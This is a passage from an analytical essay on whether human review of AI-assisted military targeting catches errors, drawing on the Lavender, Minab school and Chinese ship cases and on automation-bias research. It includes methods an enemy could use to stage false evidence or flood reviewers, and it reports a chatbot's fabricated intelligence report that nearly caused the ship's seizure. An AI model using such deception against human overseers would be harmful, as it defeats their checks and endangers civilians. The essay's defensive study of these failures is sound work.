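The workload formula doesn't fully explain such short checks. One officer said he handled dozens of targets a day at 20 seconds each, but even 90 targets would take him only half an hour. He may have had other duties, or his superiors may have wanted a quick answer. He also said that he added nothing to the decision, and a reviewer who believes that has little reason to spend longer on each target. More staff would not have helped much if they were expected to take the same attitude.

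The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently.

The two accounts conflict over what Lavender was, but less over the review, because a directive can require an independent examination that busy officers then skip. The officers were describing their own work, so their testimony is better evidence of what happened than a directive is, though outsiders can't check how typical they were. None of them attributed the errors to enemy deception.

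### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers.

The school stood on land that had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound, and the main US targeting database still listed the school as a Guards facility. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated it from the compound by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database.

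The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials looked at pictures, but that these were about seven years old and did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the image from 2018. Either the officials' pictures were older than reported, or nobody recognized what was in them.

CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's targeting systems had flagged some Iranian records as outdated and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

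The warning was probably of limited use. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, reports that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. With warnings on so many records, a commander couldn't use them to identify which site was now a school. Analysts had started to update the records but gave priority to mobile and more threatening sites, so fixed sites like the school were still largely unverified when the war began. The places where civilians were most likely to have moved in therefore got the least checking, though these priorities were sensible if the aim was to hit the most dangerous targets.

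The hurry came from a plan to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, not from a need to hit any fixed building within minutes. Commanders could have removed one doubtful building from the first day's list without losing surprise, but only if someone had flagged it.

Several organizations handled the target, but if they all relied on the same outdated record, the extra checks may have added nothing. According to TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'*, the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the data and US Central Command produced the coordinates, and investigators also examined the agency that provides satellite imagery.

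The command's civilian-harm team, whose work includes mapping the civilians around a target, might have looked elsewhere for information. The Pentagon had cut the team from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site. Bloomberg's sources did not know whether the team's checks would have raised questions.

### Maven's part in the strike, and the later changes

Bloomberg's sources, who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation, said that someone entered the school site into Maven under its old label and that it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Work on target lists that used to take hours took minutes. The sources also said that some personnel relied too much on the software and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it,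 and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

These accounts do not establish whether Maven first proposed the school. Gupta notes that a former senior defence official warned the Washington Post against assuming that it did, because the site had probably been on American target lists for years. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting also does not establish that an AI system decided on the attack by itself. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that former officials blamed people rather than AI.

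Staff working from an old list without AI could have made the same mistake. Maven's most likely contributions were a faster pace and a belief that the software had done some of the checking. Failing to check because of that belief is an error of omission like those in the automation-bias experiments.

The Pentagon's final report could settle some of this. Officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months, but in October 2026 the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. Advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, which gives the Pentagon a reason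 to delay declaring it complete.

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and anything that should disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that they had already caught some anomalies. There is no published count of what they missed. Palantir has a commercial interest in the result, since TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's new focus on civilian protection.

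The change is good if the software can reach evidence outside the faulty record. At Minab, that evidence would have been the analyst's 2019 note or a recent satellite picture. If the software can search only the main database, it will find a consistent but wrong description of the target as a military site. Reviewers may also check less themselves now that Maven has the function some of them had wrongly assumed it already had.

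### The report on a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN described an error that people caught. During the war that spring, an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot some intelligence about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

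Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that armed personnel were preparing to board a Chinese ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at an analyst's report. They found that the analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation. The account rests on four anonymous sources, as NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* notes, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

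The published accounts don't explain what prompted the closer look, who carried it out or what evidence the officials used. Keating also writes that it is unknown how they discovered the error. A routine last check could have caught it, in which case the system worked, though very late. It could equally have been one sceptical person who happened to be on duty.

The standard format probably made the error harder to notice. Commanders were used to trusting such reports because they normally come from an established process of collection and analysis. The chatbot's report looked the same but had no such process behind it. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that, according to officials who spoke to CNN, the government has no single standard for checking what AI produces.

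The officials were better placed to catch an error than the commanders who approved the school as a target, because they were considering a single ship and a mistake could have started a fight with China. The report therefore got a second look that one target among 1,000 was unlikely to get.

### Whether approval amounts to control

Matthew Fecteau, a US Army information operations officer, argues in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) that human judgment remained central to targeting in Iran. Analysts verified intelligence, lawyers reviewed it and commanders made the final decisions, as Army doctrine requires. He thinks flawed intelligence was a more likely cause of the Minab strike than AI, and says people validated the target with satellite imagery. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that people will always make the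 final decision on what to shoot.

Witnesses were less reassured at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a hearing the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held in Congress on 16 September. Oliverio reports that Anna Mysyshyn, director of the Institute for Innovative Governance, argued that an approval button does not show that a person is in control. The five listed witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none represented the Pentagon or Palantir.

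Fecteau and Mysyshyn could both be right, because he mainly describes who had the authority to approve a strike, while she asks whether that person could have recognized a bad one. Fecteau himself warns that people may increasingly "validate model logic rather than independently challenge it". By his account, people reviewed and approved the target at Minab. This supports his claim that humans were involved, but it is poor evidence that their involvement protected anyone.

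The disagreement would be easier to settle with figures on how many nominations reviewers rejected and how many of those were wrong, but the Pentagon has not published them for the first day. If reviewers rejected 200 of 1,200 nominations and most of the 200 were wrong, they caught many errors. If they rejected only three, either the list was excellent or the review was nominal. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) looked at results instead and found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia. Harm there increased when the US introduced the AI, but that alone doesn't show that the AI was responsible.

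### Planting false data in a target list

There is no public evidence that an enemy deliberately caused any of these errors. Lavender's reported mistakes were misclassifications, the Minab record was apparently out of date, and a chatbot misread information about the ship. But in each case the false information looked ordinary by the time it reached the person deciding, and an enemy would try to make false information look ordinary too.

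An enemy's false data could be harder to catch than the Minab record. That record had an old date that software could flag, and anyone who obtained a newer picture could see the football pitch. Planted data would be recent. To make an empty building look like a headquarters, an enemy could park military vehicles outside, transmit from the roof and send people in with phones that the other side is known to track. A system that combines many sources would then show the reviewer images, intercepts and phone locations that agree and look like separate pieces of evidence, even though the enemy staged them all.

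Passing a phone to someone else may be the easiest way for an enemy to put errors into a target list. One of +972's sources said that many of Lavender's mistakes arose because a militant had given his phone to a relative or a stranger. Those handovers were apparently innocent, but a militant who knew about the tracking could do the same on purpose.

Checking the source is also less reliable against deception. If the chatbot misread an accurate cargo manifest, an official could find the mistake by reading the manifest. But if the manifest was forged, reading it would have supported the false report, and officials would have needed other evidence, such as a port inspection.

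An enemy can also use up reviewers' time. Suppose the ten reviewers in the earlier illustration have 100 nominations to review, of which 5 are wrong, and the enemy adds 100 false sites that the software also nominates. The reviewers can properly check only 60% of the list. Even if they recognize the enemy's sites as easily as ordinary errors, they approve about 55 wrong targets instead of 1.

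## Measures that make review effective against deception

Adding reviewers would allow more time for each target on a flooded list, but every reviewer could still approve an empty building that an enemy has disguised as a headquarters. To stop that kind of error, reviewers need evidence the enemy hasn't corrupted, and the time, attention and authority to act on it. Several measures could supply these, but no published trial seems to have tested any of them on a weapon crew facing a live opponent. In most of the relevant experiments, researchers planted the errors, and the combat cases were accidents.

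### A second sensor based on different physics

A radar detects reflected radio waves, while a thermal camera detects heat. A transmitter that sends false echoes to the radar creates no heat where the false target appears, so a camera pointed there should show nothing. Infrared satellites can detect the heat of a ballistic missile launch, so a crew has reason to doubt a missile track if the satellites detected no launch.

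The second sensor has to report early enough to leave time for review. If a ship's camera can identify an object only within 15 km, the ship in the earlier calculation has 18 seconds to review a 300 m/s missile and no time to review a 900 m/s one. Cloud can also block the camera's view.

Crews need a rule for when the sensors disagree. Suppose a deception fools each of two sensors 20% of the time, independently, and each sensor fails to confirm a real missile 10% of the time. If the crew fires only when both sensors agree, the deception succeeds 4% of the time, but 19% of real missiles go unconfirmed. If the crew fires when either sensor reports a missile, only 1% of real missiles go unconfirmed, but the deception succeeds 36% of the time. An enemy who knows that both sensors must agree can protect a real missile by putting smoke in front of the camera. The 4% figure also holds only if the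 deception fools each sensor independently, which a heated decoy with radar reflectors would not do.

A second source helps a reviewer only if it bears on the question the reviewer has to answer. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, when Ramos led an American Ranger platoon. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, but they shot at the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos doesn't attribute the mistake to deception. He had to determine who his snipers had seen, and the intercepts were evidence only that enemy fighters were nearby.

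### Raw returns and facts a crew can check

A console could show how many echoes support a track, how strong they are and when the last one arrived. This would expose tracks that software has built from a few doubtful echoes. Showing basic facts about the equipment might help even more. The crew of USS Gettysburg might have held fire if their screens had shown that the ship's IFF wasn't working.

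*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. A crew with a minute to decide therefore probably needs a few facts it can check at a glance rather than a detailed explanation, while a specialist elsewhere examines the full radar data. This arrangement requires trained staff and a data link that survives jamming, and a good enough imitation of a radar echo would still pass review.

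McCoppin and colleagues suggest comparing an image classifier's saliency map with a model of where people would look, because a mismatch may indicate that the image was manipulated. They also note that attacks can fool models of human attention, so this check shares a weakness with the saliency map.

### Judging before seeing the machine's label

Software could hide a label until the reviewer has recorded an answer, because the label can influence what the reviewer sees in a blurred picture. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

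*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three such designs online. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI recognized that ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds for them, or answer before seeing them and then decide whether to change their answer.

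When the AI was wrong, people working without it picked the right ingredient 49% of the time. That fell to 8% for people who saw its advice immediately and 27% for people using the forcing designs. The forcing designs also reduced the share who followed the wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%. If a weapon's reviewers followed wrong suggestions at the same rates, the forcing designs would raise the share of errors they catch from 36% to 52%.

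The three designs didn't differ significantly, and overall accuracy was about the same with or without forcing. People found the forcing designs more complex. Those who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when its AI was wrong, so a crew's preferences may be a poor guide to which display to buy.

Another experiment suggests that wrong advice can undo much of the benefit of judging first. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 150 people judged three criminal cases from witness statements, and in the last case an AI's assessment contradicted the statements. People who judged that case before seeing the assessment were right 66% of the time, compared with 37% for those who had already seen it. But when the first group then saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or modify it, only 43% gave the right answer, which was not statistically significantly different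 from the 34% among people who had seen it from the start. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases also found no significant difference once both groups had seen the assessment.

In the first experiment, only 25 of 150 people fully accepted the AI's wrong assessment. Many of the others settled on a "medium" probability of guilt, and a weapon's reviewer with that much doubt might still hold fire. The result is still a reason not to let reviewers simply revise their first answer. Software could lock that answer and, after a disagreement, block the engagement until someone finds independent evidence.

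Professionals seem harder to sway. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists, eight of whom recorded a diagnosis before seeing what an AI had flagged. These eight reported 65% of the flagged findings as present, compared with 71% for those who saw the flags immediately. After seeing the AI's output, they changed their answers in only about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with it. On findings where experts usually agree, they were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the other group. When the AI was right, they were right slightly less often, 94% compared with 96%. With so few participants, these differences are uncertain.

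Judging first added no clear delay, but the radiologists typically spent more than two minutes on each image, longer than an air-defence crew usually has. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. Hiding the label therefore seems best suited to target lists and images that a trained person can read. It helps little with a radar symbol, and a realistic decoy will fool both the reviewer and the machine.

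### Gaining time for a second look

An aircraft that reports a 300 m/s missile at 100 km gives the ship in the earlier example about five minutes for review instead of one. This works only if the aircraft is in the air when the attack comes, its warning gets through any jamming, and the crew uses the extra minutes to look for independent evidence.

Tighter firing criteria, like those the British inquiry wanted after the Tornado's loss, reduce the number of wrong identifications that reach the crew. But a system limited to known enemy missiles could miss a new type, and an enemy who learned the criteria could fly a real missile just outside them.

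Commanders can decide before an operation which targets a crew may engage immediately and which must wait. A strike on a building can often wait for days, and a crew can hold fire on a lone aircraft far from anything it could damage. Deciding this in advance spares the crew from weighing the danger in a few seconds. An enemy may exploit such a rule by sending a missile along an airliner's route at an airliner's speed.

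If a crew can abort an interceptor after launch, they can continue the review while it is in flight. Aborting uses up the interceptor, and if the target proves real, there may be no time for another shot. The ability to abort also gives the enemy another way to deceive the crew. On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, a genuine radio call told the ship to stop shooting. An enemy could broadcast the same words during a real attack, so crews need a very quick way to authenticate such calls.

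This extra time doesn't help if the operator misunderstands what the system will do during it. An operator who has forgotten that the weapon is in automatic mode might begin a 20-second check, only for the weapon to fire after five seconds. A similar misunderstanding led to the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003. An operator who makes the opposite mistake may wait for the system to fire at a real missile while the system is waiting for approval.

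An enemy can alternate heavy raids with quiet periods so that commanders keep switching the weapon's mode, which makes confusion about the current mode more likely. A countdown could help by showing that the weapon will fire in 12 seconds unless someone stops it. Crews could also confirm the mode aloud whenever it changes.

### False targets in live work

Airport screeners also look for things that almost never appear. Many airports use threat image projection, which adds a recorded X-ray image of a threat, such as a gun or bomb, to the image of a passenger's bag, then shows the screener whether they caught it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many airports retrain screeners who score low, under EU rules. At the airport they studied, screeners caught 88% of the projected threats.

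That score may overstate how well screeners would find real threats. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, their answers suggested that 34% of projected threats had visible flaws or appeared in unrealistic places, such as a gun on top of a small purse. If screeners caught all of these, they caught only about 82% of the rest. These problems affected 65% of the images of loose items in trays but 8% of the images of bags.

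A similar method could work for target lists. Suppose one nomination in 1,000 is wrong, and software adds 50 false ones to every 1,000. About 5% of the nominations the reviewer sees are then wrong, and the reviewer has about 5% more work. After the reviewer decides on a false nomination that the software added, the software removes it from the list and shows the reviewer whether the decision was correct.

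Planting false tracks on a live air-defence display would be much riskier. The system must never launch an interceptor at one, and a crew that suspects a test may ignore a real missile. Planting them only while another battery is covering the area would be safer.

Experiments give some support for periodically showing reviewers many targets and giving them feedback. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched 1,000 simulated bags, 2% of which contained a target. The researchers interspersed blocks of 40 bags in which half contained targets and people received feedback. People then missed rare targets no more often than common ones, but they also raised more false alarms. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, this was the only one of seven remedies that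 improved detection of rare targets. The others included forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together.

Such blocks also made people better at telling targets from harmless items in the study of newly trained airport screeners described earlier and in another of cytologists. But the effect can wear off within a few dozen searches. The added targets also have to resemble the real ones. Adding a water bottle as a frequent target didn't help people find a rare gun. Practice with false missile tracks may therefore do little to prepare a reviewer for decoy launchers.

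Feedback can also make people overcorrect. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people too ready to report one. Feedback to crews should therefore cover their mistaken vetoes as well as the errors they miss.

### Training with deliberate failures

Crews can experience failures in a simulator without endangering aircraft. In 2008, Bahner and colleagues trained 24 people to use an automated aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated plant. Those who met wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the relevant data before accepting the aid's advice than those who had not. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who checked least. The sample was too small to estimate reliably how much such training would raise the share of errors caught.

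The Defense Science Board called for "unbriefed surprises" in Patriot training, but *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) warns that a surprise becomes routine if crews rehearse it often enough. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) argues that replaying the events of 2003 isn't enough, because future anomalies may be different. Instructors can vary the failures and include odd-looking tracks that the machine has identified correctly. Without such tracks, crews may learn to reject anything unusual.

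*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes regular exercises that test whether people recognize mistakes in an AI's advice. Its main example is healthcare, but a targeting team could run the same kind of drill.

Training also depends on developers telling crews where the system fails. Hawley and colleagues cite research in which people coped with imperfect automation if they knew in advance what its faults were and where they came from, but automation less than 75% reliable was worse than none. If a deception pushes the machine below that level on one type of target, the crew may do better to turn off the machine's advice for that type. But they would first have to notice the drop, and an enemy will look for failures that nobody has rehearsed.

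### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 30% of the machine's errors and vetoes 10% of its correct identifications, and either of them can stop an engagement. If each misses a share $m$ and their misses have a correlation of $r$, the earlier formula for correlated errors gives the share that both miss:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + r\,m(1-m)$$

The table assumes that their false vetoes have the same correlation.

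| Correlation | Errors both miss | Correct targets that either vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 10% |

Reviewers' misses can be correlated even if the reviewers never speak to each other. Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer misses 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Each reviewer misses 30% overall, so if their misses were independent, 9% of errors would get past both. But together they miss 1% of the easy errors and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% on average. An enemy who induces only hard errors gets 25% of them past both reviewers.

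*Errors in visual search* similarly reports that people missed clearly visible targets almost at random, so a second look had a good chance of finding them. When targets were hard to see, people were more likely to miss the same ones again. Chen and Howe also report Wolfe's finding that when one searcher misses a target, a second searcher tends to miss it too.

Chen and Howe compared double reading, in which two people search each image, with a system in which one person searched each image plus many extra images with planted targets. The workload was the same. In two small laboratory experiments, they found no convincing evidence that planting targets helped people tell targets from non-targets better than double reading did. A unit that can't find more reviewers might therefore get similar results from its existing ones by planting targets.

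A second reviewer helps more if they work from different evidence and can't see the first reviewer's answer. One could check the radar data while the other looks for a friendly flight or calls a nearby unit. Using two reviewers doubles the staff needed for each decision, and it also takes longer if they work one after the other.

### Authority to refuse and longer service in post

Penalties can change how much doubt a reviewer needs before vetoing a target. In the earlier example, where both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the threshold for evidence of an error was 19. If a false veto hurts the reviewer's career five times as much as approving a wrong target, the threshold rises to 95. The reviewer may still have the formal power to veto but will seldom use it.

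A commander can promise not to punish reviewers for refusing in good faith, and can examine doubtful approvals as closely as doubtful refusals. Reviewers would probably then wrongly reject more attacks, though scores on planted targets could identify reviewers who refuse too often. The evidence for this protection comes more from accident investigations than from measured catch rates. Navy investigators, for example, found too little "forceful backup", or crew members speaking up to correct mistakes, on the USS Gettysburg. Protecting reviewers who refuse does not help when a deception gives them no reason for doubt.

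Experience may help reviewers find such reasons. Hawley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that US Patriot officers could qualify for a control post in about eight months and enlisted operators in about nine. Their Israeli counterparts needed at least 31 months to qualify as control officers, and American air traffic controllers at regional centres needed 28 to 40 months. Israeli crews also took regular practical exams, and anyone who failed came off alert duty automatically.

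The comparison includes no catch rates, so these figures don't show that longer preparation stops more errors. Longer preparation still makes sense for a weapon whose operators must judge ambiguous tracks quickly. The Army would have to keep people in the same post longer, which could slow their careers. Long service with a reliable machine can also make crews complacent, so experienced crews too need to face failures introduced on purpose.

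### Trials with real crews and live deception

Hawley reports that the Army assumed Patriot operators could compensate for the system's known classification errors but never verified this in testing. The Army's test rules treated soldiers' performance as a support issue, separate from system performance. Evaluators often thought questionnaires were enough to assess how soldiers performed, but a questionnaire can't reveal a false track that the crew never noticed.

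A better trial would have an ordinary crew operate working equipment while a separate team tried to deceive the equipment. Testers would count both the errors the crew caught and the correct identifications it vetoed.

Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty. If a crew's true miss rate is $m$, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ independent trials is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence bound:

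$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If reviewers miss no errors in 60 trials, their miss rate could still be as high as about 5%. Testers need about 300 trials without a miss to show that the rate is below 1%. With one miss in 300 trials, the rate could be as high as about 1.6%.

Errors in the trial also have to be fairly rare, or the crew will expect them. If one identification in ten is wrong, 300 errors require 3,000 identifications, which take 100 hours at two minutes each.

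The trials also have to be independent. Suppose ten crews face 30 deceptions each, and results within a crew have a correlation of 0.1. The 300 trials then provide about as much information as 77 independent ones, so the limit is about 4% instead of 1%.

An enemy who adapts weakens the result further. Suppose the 300 trials use ten kinds of deception, 30 times each, and the crew catches them all. The upper limit on the miss rate for any one kind is still about 10%, and the enemy can use whichever kind works best. The trials provide no limit for a kind that nobody has tried. Testers should let the deceiving team watch the crew and change its methods, even though this breaks the formula's assumption of identical trials. The result would then describe how the crew did against one capable opponent, and testers would have to repeat the trials as software and enemy methods changed.

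### When slower review costs too much

Many of these measures take time, and critics can reasonably object that a slower crew will lose engagements it should have won. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how many identifications are wrong. Let $e$ be that share, $\Delta c$ the amount by which the check raises the catch rate, and $\ell$ the share of correct engagements lost through delay or false vetoes. The check does more good than harm if

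$$e \times \Delta c \times \text{harm of a wrong engagement} > (1-e) \times \ell \times \text{harm of a lost one}$$

Suppose a check raises the share of wrong engagements that reviewers catch by 50 percentage points but loses 10% of correct engagements, and that losing a correct engagement is as harmful as allowing a wrong one. If 18% of engagements are wrong, as for American Patriot units in 2003, then in every 100 engagements the check would stop about nine wrong ones and lose about eight correct ones. In a heavy raid where only 1% are wrong, it would stop 0.5 and lose about ten. If a deception made half of them wrong, it would stop 25 and lose five.

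The objection is therefore strongest during a real mass attack. It is weak for a planned strike on a fixed building, and it doesn't apply to checks that a crew can finish before the shooting starts, such as testing the IFF equipment or learning when friendly aircraft will return.

Where a reviewer would have neither time nor independent evidence, restricting automatic fire can prevent more mistaken engagements than adding one. Suppose 80 of a battery's 100 friendly flights each day use the same return corridor. If the battery can't fire into the corridor while they are using it, even a convincing false track there can't cause an engagement. Adding a reviewer who catches 30% of plausible errors would leave all 100 flights exposed to the other 70%. The restriction also lets real missiles through the corridor, so another defence should cover it, and commanders should vary the route before the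 enemy learns it.

Different restrictions stop different errors. Limiting Patriot's automatic fire to tracks faster than any aircraft would have protected the Tornado from it, but might not have protected the F/A-18, because the false track looked like a ballistic missile. If automatic fire switched off after a few minutes unless a commander renewed it, a brief false raid could not leave it on for the rest of the night.
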